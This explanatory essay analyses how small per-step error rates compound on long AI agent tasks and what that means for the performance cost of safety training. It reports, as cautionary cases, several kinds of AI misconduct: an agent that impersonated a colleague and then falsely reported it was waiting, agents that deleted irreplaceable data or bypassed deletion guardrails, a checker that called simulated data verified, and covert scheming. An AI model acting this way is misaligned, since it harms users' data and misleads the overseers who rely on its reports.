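# How small losses of per-step reliability compound on long AI agent tasks, and what this means for the cost of safety training

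## Agents, steps and the cost of safety training

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser, and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Agents take on jobs that require hundreds of actions, and an early error can ruin all the work that follows. Developers also train these models to be safe, meaning roughly that they should do what their makers and users intend, and this training can make them slightly worse at their work. The loss matters more on longer jobs. An agent that makes errors slightly more often will still complete nearly every short task, but a long task gives it many more chances to make one.

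Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. A program sends the user's instruction to the model, which returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The program runs the command, adds the output to the text so far and sends all of it back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final message, which may take hundreds of rounds. The main result is usually the code that the agent has changed on the user's machine, and the final message only reports on it.

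### One coding task

Anthropic's documentation for its agent software gives a small example. A user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", a code file that, judging by its name, handles logins. The agent runs the project's tests and finds that three fail. It reads auth.ts and its test file, edits auth.ts, and runs the tests again. All three now pass, and the agent tells the user in a sentence that the bug is fixed.

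A step is a decision and the action it leads to. A trajectory, or run, is the whole sequence from instruction to closing message. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides each step into a thought, an action and an observation, which is whatever the environment sends back. The runs collected for the paper averaged around 30 steps on coding and terminal tasks, and the longest reached 200.

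Steps can be counted in different ways. Anthropic counts four "turns" in the login example, though the agent used a tool five times, and in Bolin's vocabulary the entire job is a single turn. A run can also contain more steps than the task needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent that keeps failing and retrying can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty. An error rate per step therefore means little unless we know what the study counted.

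An agent's error rate also depends on its harness, the software that runs the loop, executes commands, stores notes and retries after a failure. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that the same model finishes longer tasks in a better harness. To measure what safety training did to a model, researchers therefore have to keep the harness the same.

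Suppose the agent in the login example misreads the test file and decides the tests are out of date. It rewrites them to match the faulty code, and all three pass. Its closing message is word for word the same. Every later step was competent, but the login code is still broken. A typing error in the edit would have done much less harm, because the second test run would have exposed it and the agent could have fixed it. Rahman and colleagues call a step an error when the agent commits to a decision that was wrong given the evidence it had at the time and that takes the task off course. If the run still solves the task, they say the agent recovered.

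Wang and colleagues describe an actual run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat. It opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner", then sent the question to a different colleague and reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. When the run ended, the agent had copied nothing, and the account still had the wrong name. Only two of the run's 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent, and those two determined the outcome.

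A run can cause damage and still pass. In a case from Rahman and colleagues, an agent building a software project ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment with weeks of computation behind it. The build succeeded, and the benchmark scored the run as solved.

### Scheming, and why some would restrict training

Some safety measures target one particular danger, such as scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend while appearing to comply. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares it to a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and covers it up so well that they look both lawful and unusually successful. The comparison also suggests why ordinary training is an awkward remedy. If developers penalise the scheming they can see, the model may stop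 scheming or learn to hide it better, and the two look the same to developers. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had no evidence that deployed models could suddenly turn to seriously harmful scheming, but expected the potential to grow as AIs take on more complex work and longer-term goals. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) reports less dramatic incidents from real use, including coding agents that bypassed guardrails against deleting files and lost important ones.

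This is why there is interest in changing how models learn, as well as penalising what they do. Carlsmith, in his report *Scheming AIs*, argues that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes scheming more likely. Suppose that training rewards a model for the results of its actions a month later. The model gets used to reasoning about distant consequences, and it can apply the same habits to a goal that extends beyond the month. Carlsmith acknowledges that this training puts no direct pressure on a model to care about anything after the month, and that it penalises a model for giving up reward within the month for something later. Part of his case rests on an intuition he calls "very hazy".

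If the argument is right, one response is to reward the model only over short spans. Carlsmith imagines a user who wants to make a billion dollars, legally and ethically, by the end of next year. The user has no idea how to do it but can recognise a good next step when they see one. An AI rewarded only on the user's verdict on each proposed step might help the user make the billion without itself wanting anything a year away. Process-based supervision works along these lines, rewarding individual steps by how good a judge finds them. Carlsmith acknowledges several doubts about the idea, including that such systems may not be commercially competitive with systems trained directly on long-run results.

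### Three alignment taxes

The cost of a safety measure is usually called the alignment tax. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, defines it as the extra cost of making sure that an AI system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. This includes developers' time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. The performance loss can range from none, in which case nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version, to total.

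Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, described three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post published within weeks of ChatGPT's release. A performance tax means that the aligned model does worse at something than the unaligned one would. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing and payment for human feedback. Leike roughly guessed that this tax for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was 5 to 20 per cent of GPT-3's development cost. A time-to-deployment tax is the time between having a pretrained model and having one aligned well enough to release. He put this at about nine months for GPT-3 and three months by the time he wrote. He did not expect it to keep shrinking, because more capable models would at some point need alignment techniques that did not yet exist.

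Developers had mostly measured the performance tax as a drop in benchmark scores, though scores sometimes rose, making the tax negative. Leike preferred to measure it as the extra computing power the aligned model needs when it is used to match its performance before alignment. If it has to make two attempts at every task and keep the better one, the tax is 100 per cent. If it needs four attempts on one task in ten, the tax is 30 per cent, although Leike's post gives 40 because it includes the attempt the model would have made anyway. This measure is appealing because it converts a loss of ability into a sum of money. It assumes that more attempts can recover the loss, which is more plausible for a single answer than for an agent run that has already done something irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

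The size of the tax matters because developers can avoid it by aligning their models less thoroughly. Leike considers several companies with roughly equal pretrained models. If one aligns its model more thoroughly and the model loses some ability as a result, customers who care about that ability go elsewhere. Because they can switch easily, even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, though he concedes that the products differed in other ways too. Even a company with no rivals would have some incentive to limit the tax, since a weaker product is worth less to customers and each day of delay costs sales. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple to implement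 and does little harm to general capabilities.

EA Forum's *Alignment tax* credits the researcher Paul Christiano with two general approaches to the alignment tax. One is to get developers to accept the tax, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to reduce it. Both are hard to do well without a decent estimate of the tax's size.

Leike makes one exception, for AI systems that do alignment research, because they have no customers to lose. If their work costs 1 per cent of what the next model costs to develop, a tax of 1,000 per cent raises that to only 11 per cent. He thinks that a tenfold or even a hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable in some circumstances. But this assumes that more computing power can make up for the lost performance, so the reasoning does not obviously apply to an agent that can no longer finish the research project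 at all.

### Losses that short tests miss

Some safety costs are easy to see. OpenAI spent part of the summer of 2026 tightening its safeguards after a security incident involving the company Hugging Face and early signs that a coming model might have critical cyber-attack abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists a two-week pause in part of its training, substantial engineering work, and monitoring that uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Costs like these show up in schedules and bills, but a performance tax has to be measured with a test, and the result depends on the test chosen.

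The usual tests of how much capability a model loses in safety training use short tasks. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines this loss, the alignment tax, as the drop in a model's score on a general evaluation suite from before safety training to after it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for practitioners, recommends stopping when the drop passes a set threshold, typically 2 to 5 per cent on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Each MMLU question takes one answer, so it is equivalent to a single step of an agent's task. Benchmarks built for agents involve several steps, but *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that the usual ones cannot measure reliability because they score only one attempt at each task and the tasks are fairly short.

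OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a related gap in safety testing. During limited internal use, a model for long-running tasks failed in ways the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI suspended access to the model and built new evaluations before partly restoring access. The failures were unwanted actions rather than lost ability, so the episode is only suggestive here, but evaluations that miss unwanted actions on long tasks could well miss lost ability too.

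The central claim is that a safety measure may make an agent slightly more likely to go wrong at each step. The increase may be too small to show on a benchmark of short tasks but large enough to stop the agent from finishing many long ones. One extra error per thousand steps is almost undetectable when tasks take ten steps, but it adds one error, on average, to a thousand-step task. People who follow AI progress usually make the reverse argument, that a small gain in reliability per step lets a model complete much longer tasks and so gives it a longer time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes with a stated probability.

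A developer who relies on short tests could make two mistakes. The first is to adopt a safety measure in the belief that it doesn't hurt performance, then learn from customers that the agent can no longer finish a day's work. Under commercial pressure, the developer may then drop the measure and lose whatever protection it gave. The second mistake is to overlook a measure whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Training an agent to check its work, or to ask when an instruction is unclear, might seem useless because it doesn't raise short-test scores, while on long tasks it prevents errors that would have made the agent fail.

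The claim has a mathematical part and an empirical part, and either can be wrong even if the other is right. The mathematical part covers what follows if a task consists of many dependent steps, each with a small risk of ruining the whole task. Its conclusion holds only as far as that description fits the agent. In the login example, the second run of the tests would have caught a careless edit. An agent that catches most of its slips this way will lose much less reliability over a long task than multiplying the per-step success rates suggests.

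Whether a safety measure raises the error rate, and by how much, is an empirical question. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that at least one familiar kind does. According to the paper, training models to refuse unsafe requests, a method developers carried over from chatbots, cripples multi-step agents before any threat appears, and it is a mistake to call the loss a manageable tax. Modest tests would reveal a collapse that large, without any argument about compounding. A tiny effect per step is harder to establish. Even if the arithmetic of compounding is sound, a measure that doesn't change the error rate won't make long tasks less reliable, and data on how agents in general fail at long tasks can't show whether a particular measure changes it.

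## How a small loss at each step grows with task length

Suppose a task takes n steps, all of which have to go right, and an agent gets each one right with probability p. The chance that it gets the first two right is p × p, and the chance that it gets all n right is pⁿ. An agent that is 99 per cent reliable per step completes 90 per cent of ten-step tasks and 37 per cent of hundred-step tasks. As Wang and colleagues note, its chance of completing a task falls below one half at 69 steps.

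Multiplying in this way is correct only if every step is equally reliable, an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another, and the agent never repairs an error. Real agents break all three conditions, so the formula is only a baseline.

The success rate, pⁿ, is easier to work with when written in terms of the error rate per step, ε = 1 − p. When ε is small, (1 − ε)ⁿ is very nearly exp(−εn), and *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) includes a short proof that it is never larger. The success rate therefore depends almost entirely on εn, the average number of errors in n steps. An agent that averages one error per task still completes 37 per cent of its tasks, because some runs have two or three errors and others have none. The way a study counts steps has little effect on εn. If one study counts two of another study's steps as one, its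 error rate per step is about twice as high and its tasks have half as many steps, so εn is about the same.

The formula also gives the longest task that an agent can complete with a chosen probability s. Setting pⁿ equal to s and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(s) / ln(p), or roughly ln(1/s) / ε.

This is the step horizon, and the result is Proposition 1 of *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). The horizon is about 0.69/ε for a success rate of 50 per cent and about 0.22/ε for 80 per cent, a third as long. For a success rate of 99 per cent, tasks can be only about one sixty-ninth as long as for 50 per cent. The approximation is good when per-step reliability is high and gets worse as reliability falls. At 99 per cent per step, it gives a 50 per cent horizon of 69.3 steps, compared with the exact figure of 69.0. At 90 per cent, it gives 6.9 instead of 6.6.

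### LeCun's argument and its reverse

The formula is best known from an argument that today's language models are bound to fail. Yann LeCun, a machine-learning researcher then at Meta and New York University, made it in March 2023 at a debate held by the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness. Language models are autoregressive, meaning that they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on the ones before it. In slides from later that year, LeCun (2023) writes e for the probability that any one token takes the model outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as answers get longer. He called this unfixable "without a major redesign". In posts copied on a Japanese page of notes, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he accepted that training can make e smaller but did not accept that it can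 remove the problem.

Sinha and colleagues start from LeCun's assumptions but reach a much more optimistic conclusion. LeCun holds the error rate fixed and lengthens the answer, so the chance of success falls toward zero. Sinha and colleagues instead fix the success rate and ask how long a task can be as the error rate falls, and they find that this length grows without limit. Both calculations are correct. A model with any constant, nonzero error rate will eventually fail if the task is long enough, but whether this matters depends on how long people's tasks are and on whether error rates keep falling.

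Their version explains how a model can improve a great deal while its progress seems to stop on a benchmark of single questions. A model that gets half its steps right has a 50 per cent horizon of one step. To double that horizon t times, it needs a step accuracy of 2 to the power −1/2ᵗ. The first doubling takes a gain of 21 percentage points, to 70.7 per cent. The tenth, from 512 steps to 1,024, takes a gain of only 0.07 points, from 99.86 to 99.93 per cent.

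The horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate, so halving the error rate only doubles the horizon. People sometimes overstate this result. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) cites it as showing that small improvements on subtasks could bring "exponential improvements in achievable task lengths", and Sinha and colleagues use similar words in their abstract. The horizon grows exponentially over time only if developers keep halving the error rate at regular intervals.

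Sinha and colleagues write about gains in step accuracy, and their experiments, which mostly have models keep a running sum, do not involve safety training. But the same formula applies to losses. If raising step accuracy from 99.86 to 99.93 per cent doubles the horizon, a safety measure that lowers accuracy from 99.93 to 99.86 per cent halves it.

### What a tenth of a percentage point costs

Suppose an agent gets 99.9 per cent of its steps right, and a safety measure lowers this to 99.8 per cent. These numbers are invented to illustrate the effect.

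| Steps in the task | Success at 99.9% per step | Success at 99.8% per step | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 99.0% | 98.0% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 81.9% | 8.6 |
| 346 | 70.7% | 50.0% | 20.7 |
| 693 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 13.5% | 23.3 |
| 2,000 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 11.7 |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.7 |

When the error rate doubles from one step in a thousand to two, the 50 per cent horizon falls from about 693 steps to 346, and the 80 per cent horizon from 223 to 111. The proportional loss depends on the ratio of the two error rates, whatever the target success rate. A drop of a tenth of a percentage point in per-step reliability therefore shortens a good agent's horizon by a much larger fraction than a poor agent's.

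| Reliability before | Reliability after | 50% horizon before | 50% horizon after | Horizon lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.9% | 6.6 steps | 6.5 steps | 1% |
| 99% | 98.9% | 69 steps | 63 steps | 9% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 693 steps | 346 steps | 50% |
| 99.99% | 99.89% | 6,931 steps | 630 steps | 91% |

A developer could reasonably ignore a loss of this size in the first agent, but in the last agent it would undo most of the gains from years of progress.

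Whether a safety measure shortens the horizon by a larger proportion as models improve depends on whether the loss it causes stays the same size. Suppose a measure causes an agent to abandon one harmless but necessary action in every thousand, however capable the agent is otherwise. Because this adds a fixed amount to the error rate, even an agent that made no other mistakes would have a 50 per cent horizon of only 693 steps. Suppose instead that a measure makes all the agent's ordinary mistakes 10 per cent more common. The horizon then shortens by about 9 per cent, both for today's model and for one that makes a hundredth as many mistakes. A developer can't tell which case applies by measuring the loss on a single model.

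A loss of per-step reliability shortens the horizon by less than an equal gain lengthens it. Starting from 99.9 per cent, a gain of 0.05 points adds 693 steps to the 50 per cent horizon, but a loss of 0.05 points removes only 231. For small changes in the per-step reliability p, Sinha and colleagues approximate the change in the horizon as ln(2)/(1 − p)² times the change in p. Because of the square, they say that the benefit of a fixed gain grows quadratically as p approaches 1. The approximation works only when the change is small compared with the error rate. For the drop from 99.9 to 99.8 per cent, it predicts a loss of 693 steps, which is the whole horizon and twice the true loss.

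### Tasks can be too long as well as too short

In the first table, the gap between the agents' success rates widens up to about 693 steps and then narrows. Since 0.998 is almost exactly 0.999 squared, the weaker agent's success rate at any length is the square of the stronger one's. If the stronger agent succeeds with probability x, the gap is x − x², which is largest when x is one half and the weaker agent succeeds a quarter of the time. Both agents nearly always succeed on ten-step tasks and nearly always fail on 5,000-step tasks. A benchmark made up of either kind would show a gap of one percentage point or less, even though one agent's horizon is twice the other's.

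A smaller rise in the error rate produces a narrow gap at every length. If the safety measure raises the error rate by a tenth, from 0.1 to 0.11 per cent, the gap peaks at only 3.5 points, at around 950 steps. Researchers would need many runs to distinguish success rates that close together. The best test length also increases as agents improve. If errors become ten times rarer, the gap is widest on tasks ten times as long, so a benchmark that suits one generation of agents may be too short for the next.

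On very long tasks, the gap in percentage points understates how far the weaker agent falls behind. At 2,000 steps the gap has shrunk to less than 12 points, yet the stronger agent completes more than seven tasks for each one the weaker agent completes. Leike's measure of the alignment tax, the extra computing power needed to match the original model's performance, shows the difference more clearly. If failed runs do no damage and the developer can tell which runs have succeeded, the agent can try again until it succeeds. For each completed task, the weaker agent then needs 1 per cent more attempts than the stronger one at ten steps, 11 per cent more at 100 and 172 per cent more at 1,000. By this measure, the tax keeps rising with task length, even where the gap in success rates is narrowing.

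### Where real agents depart from the formula

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind LeCun's version of the argument: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model cannot recover from them. He expects success to fall more gently if any of these is false. Chen and colleagues found departures from independent compounding in both directions in the research they surveyed, including runs that went completely off course instead of degrading gradually. They call independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", which seems fair.

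A constant error rate is the least believable of the three. An agent is much less likely to go wrong listing the files in a folder than deciding what a failing test means. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, make this objection to LeCun at the level of tokens. They argue that only about 5 to 10 per cent of tokens are key, meaning that getting them right depends on distant context, and that the rest become more predictable as the text goes on. If k of the n tokens are key, the chance of a correct answer depends mostly on k, so (1 − e)ᵏ is a better approximation than (1 − e)ⁿ. They suggest that k grows more slowly than n and may level off, in which case reliability would eventually stop falling as the text gets longer.

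This would explain how models write many coherent pages, when an error rate of 1 per cent per token would give them only even odds of getting through about 70 tokens without a mistake. But Arbuzov and colleagues built their case from other researchers' findings, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. They also leave the link between tokens and an agent's steps to future work. If agents' tasks do depend on a few key decisions, the average error rate could be a poor guide to how much a safety measure reduces success on long tasks. A measure that made an agent worse at routine commands, where mistakes are easy to correct, might have almost no effect on success, while one that slightly impaired its key decisions could ruin many runs and hardly change the average error rate.

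It is also unsafe to measure p on isolated steps and put the result into the formula, because a step that looks easy in a test may be harder halfway through a job. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, models that make single tool calls accurately often fail at tasks that require several calls in a row as the situation changes.

The formula also assumes a fixed number of steps, but retries and extra checks can add more. If checking doubles the number of steps, the agent is more likely to complete the task only if its error rate per step falls by more than half.

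The independence assumption is harder to judge. *Beyond pass@1* tests the formula on 23,392 runs by ten models and concludes that reliability falls faster than the formula predicts. One model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8 per cent of short tasks. On tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts 0.758⁴, or 33 per cent, but the actual rate was 22.2 per cent. Mean success over the ten models, however, fell more slowly than predicted. It was 76.3 per cent on short tasks and 50.5 per cent on long ones, where the same calculation gives roughly 34 per cent. This comparison is crude because an average hides differences between models, but it makes a general rule of faster decay hard to accept.

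Where reliability does fall faster, the paper suggests that agents persist in their mistakes instead of recovering, and *Beyond the Leaderboard* offers a similar explanation. Failure to recover can't fully explain the faster fall. The formula already assumes that the first error ruins the task, so what the agent does afterwards doesn't affect the prediction. If errors were concentrated in fewer runs, with the same average rate, more runs would be free of errors and success would be higher than predicted. Success can be lower than predicted only if steps are less reliable in longer tasks. The steps may be harder, for example, or small early slips that don't ruin the task may make later errors more likely.

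Recovery, by contrast, lengthens the horizon. An agent that repairs nine errors in ten has a horizon about ten times as long as the formula gives for its raw error rate. A safety measure that doubled the raw error rate would still halve this longer horizon if the agent kept repairing the same share of its errors.

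## Recovery, repeated mistakes and error rates that change during a run

Safety training could also change how often an agent repairs its errors. The recovery rate r is the share of errors that the agent notices and repairs before they ruin the task. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, the effective error rate, which counts only unrepaired errors, is ε(1 − r). The agent then completes a task of n steps with probability (1 − ε(1 − r))ⁿ, and its 50 per cent horizon is about 0.69/(ε(1 − r)) steps.

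Suppose an agent makes an error on 1 per cent of its steps (ε) and repairs 90 per cent of those errors (r). One step in a thousand then leaves an error that the agent never repairs, and the horizon is 693 steps. If r falls to 80 per cent, two steps in a thousand leave a lasting error and the horizon halves to 346, even though the agent still gets 99 per cent of its steps right at the first attempt.

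A test of isolated steps can't detect this loss, because the model chooses its next action from a history with no errors to repair. To measure r, researchers would have to plant an error in the history and count how often the agent fixes it. Planting errors this way would reveal the fall from 90 to 80 per cent.

The table compares several ways in which a safety measure might affect this agent. The numbers are illustrative.

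| Effect of the safety measure | Steps right first time | Recovery rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 90% | 693 steps |
| Ordinary errors become a tenth more common | 98.9% | 90% | 630 steps |
| The agent repairs slightly fewer errors | 99.0% | 89% | 630 steps |
| The agent repairs far fewer errors | 99.0% | 80% | 346 steps |
| One extra error per thousand steps, always irreparable | 98.9% | 82% | 346 steps |

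Ordinary extra errors shorten the horizon by only 9 per cent, because the agent repairs nine in ten of them. The same number of errors that it cannot repair halves the horizon, even though first-attempt accuracy falls to 98.9 per cent in both cases.

Repairing errors adds few steps. If 1 per cent of steps go wrong and each repair takes ten steps, the task becomes only about a tenth longer.

A content filter can crash a run, and the agent then has no chance to recover, however good it is at correcting itself. Wang and colleagues scanned Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed runs in which agents tried to answer questions from two general-assistant benchmarks. Magentic-One, a system in which one agent coordinates several others, produced 58 of them. In 26 of these 58, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the coordinating agent, and the run crashed. In 25 of those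 crashed runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The collection contains only failures, so it can't show how often the filter blocks a step, and some of the runs had already gone wrong before the crash.

### Errors that agents could have caught

To recover from an error, an agent has to notice it and then undo its effects, so the recovery rate r is the product of two success rates. An agent that notices 95 per cent of its errors and undoes the effects of 95 per cent of those has an r of about 90 per cent. If both rates drop to 90 per cent, r falls to 81 per cent and the horizon shrinks by nearly half.

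Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. They had an AI model, Claude, read each run and trace the failure to the earliest error that led to it. Most of these errors were wrong decisions or invented facts. In the runs from the Who&When dataset, the median error came 18 per cent of the way through, and the failure typically appeared after another two-thirds of the run. Misread observations stayed hidden for a median of 8.5 steps, compared with 5 for invented facts.

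In 68 of the 95 runs, the agents received or produced evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. They acted on it in only seven of those runs. In 41, no agent mentioned the evidence, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. For example, one checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

In 29 of these failed runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents made a new plan that changed their next action but kept the false belief behind the old plan, so they soon got stuck again in a slightly different way.

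The study can't provide a value for r, because runs in which an agent fully repaired its error would often have succeeded and so been left out of the sample. This selection partly explains the lack of complete repairs. The labels are also uncertain, since people have not yet checked them directly. In 59 per cent of the Who&When runs, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the step that human annotators had called decisive, though the two labels have slightly different meanings. The study does suggest that agents miss many errors that they have the information to catch. A safety measure that affected how carefully an agent reads its own results could therefore raise or lower r substantially.

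Wang and colleagues also cite a study of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error usually came early and its symptoms much later. A constant risk per step can produce early errors in failed runs, so early errors alone don't show that most of the risk lies at the start. If an agent facing constant risk completes half its tasks, the median fatal error in its failed runs comes 42 per cent of the way through. If it completes only one task in forty, the median is 18 per cent, the same as in the Who&When runs. Agents also tend to keep working after a fatal error, which makes the run longer and the error look earlier.

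### Models that see their own mistakes

An error that the agent fails to remove can make further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that supplied the plan and the knowledge, so the model only had to carry out the instructions. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

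The researchers scored the task in two ways. A run succeeded only if the model made no mistakes. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so that one mistake didn't make every later turn count as a new error.

The first tests used open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning beforehand. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3 32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

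This decline could have come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced each model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length did some harm. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell further, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and after many mistakes, another mistake is a likely continuation.

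Larger models stayed accurate over more turns, but they were no better at handling earlier mistakes. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell as the researchers added errors to the history.

By contrast, Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to think before answering had about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have made the models focus on getting the answer right instead of continuing the text. Or the models may have approached each turn afresh because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the history. When Sinha and colleagues read the reasoning, they found that the models did not refer to their previous answers.

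Simpler remedies worked less well:

- Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not stop self-conditioning.
- Telling models to recheck the whole sum at every turn helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text used up their context and they then failed more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.
- Deleting older turns did help, but this task needs only the latest total.

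The finding that thinking stops self-conditioning is based on one family of models. It also concerns whether errors lead to more errors, and provides little evidence about whether models repair them. If a thinking model receives a wrong total and adds the next number correctly, it gets a perfect score for that turn, but its final total is still wrong.

Self-conditioning cannot explain why Qwen3 32B made its first mistake so soon, because its history contained no mistakes before then. Self-conditioning matters only when an agent can continue after an error. A repaired error usually stays in the agent's history and might still make the next error more likely. Sinha and colleagues did not test histories containing repaired errors.

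They looked for similar behaviour in more realistic tasks by searching failed runs, which another team had annotated, for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes until the run failed. They estimated that this happened in about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33 per cent on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48 per cent on ALFWorld (a text-based simulation of household chores). These figures are rough because an agent may repeat a failed search after seeing itself fail, or because it can't think of anything better.

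In a separate test, the researchers measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn while getting the sum right at least 80 per cent of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning, managed no more than six. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The large benefit of reasoning suggests that a safety measure might do hidden damage if it led a model to reason less. The model could become worse at long sequences and self-conditioning could return, but the experiments did not test such a measure.

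### Error rates on longer tasks

The risk of error at each step may also rise because long tasks demand more of an agent's memory and planning. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks by adding subtasks that an agent could not skip. They collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and a robot simulator. Success rates generally held steady or declined gradually over the first few additions, then dropped sharply. The drop came almost immediately on websites and later on operating systems and databases.

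If the error rate were constant, success would fall fastest at the beginning. The sharp drop therefore suggests that steps become less reliable once a task passes a certain length. The study plots success against the number of subtasks, so the drop could also occur because each added subtask required more steps than the one before.

Early planning mistakes were especially damaging because later work depended on them. In one of the paper's database examples, an agent builds a table but fails to exclude deleted records. Every later analysis uses that table, so all the results come out too high, even if the agent carries out each analysis perfectly.

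*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports a similar curve for older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. In its most agent-like test, the model had to follow a hidden chain of links, using a tool to reveal each one. DeepSeek-V3 completed every chain of two or four links, 67 per cent of those with eight and 27 per cent of those with sixteen. A constant error rate that gave 27 per cent at sixteen links would give only 72 per cent at four. Across long runs of all kinds, accuracy per step fell from 58 per cent in the first third to 44 per cent in the last. If steps that correctly build on an earlier wrong answer are also scored as wrong, part of this fall comes from old errors carrying forward.

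Mittal's projections are unreliable. Mittal says success follows a constant-rate formula, despite the falling accuracy, and puts average reliability at 0.61 per step. He or she then projects 42 per cent success on eight-step tasks and 24 per cent on hundred-step tasks. But the formula gives about 2 per cent for eight steps (0.61⁸) and practically zero for a hundred (0.61¹⁰⁰).

Mittal also found that shortening the history made performance decline faster, whereas Sinha and colleagues found that it helped. The tasks may explain the difference. An agent keeping a running sum needs only the latest total from its history, but one tracking several account balances, as in one of Mittal's tests, may lose information it needs when the history is shortened.

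The largest of these studies found less uniform results. *Beyond pass@1* tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The shortest tasks would take a person up to five minutes, and the longest would take two hours or more. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 completed runs.

Performance declined much more on some types of work than on others. On a score that gives credit for partly finished tasks, software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. Web research fell from 0.80 to 0.63, and document processing only from 0.74 to 0.71. One reason is that tasks that take a person the same amount of time can require different numbers of steps. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of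 the same length needs 15 to 25.

Models with similar success rates on short tasks could have very different rates on long ones. These are the success rates of six of the ten models in the standard harness.

| Model | Tasks of up to 5 minutes | Tasks of 2 hours or more |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 79.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 79.8% |
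| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 54.5% |

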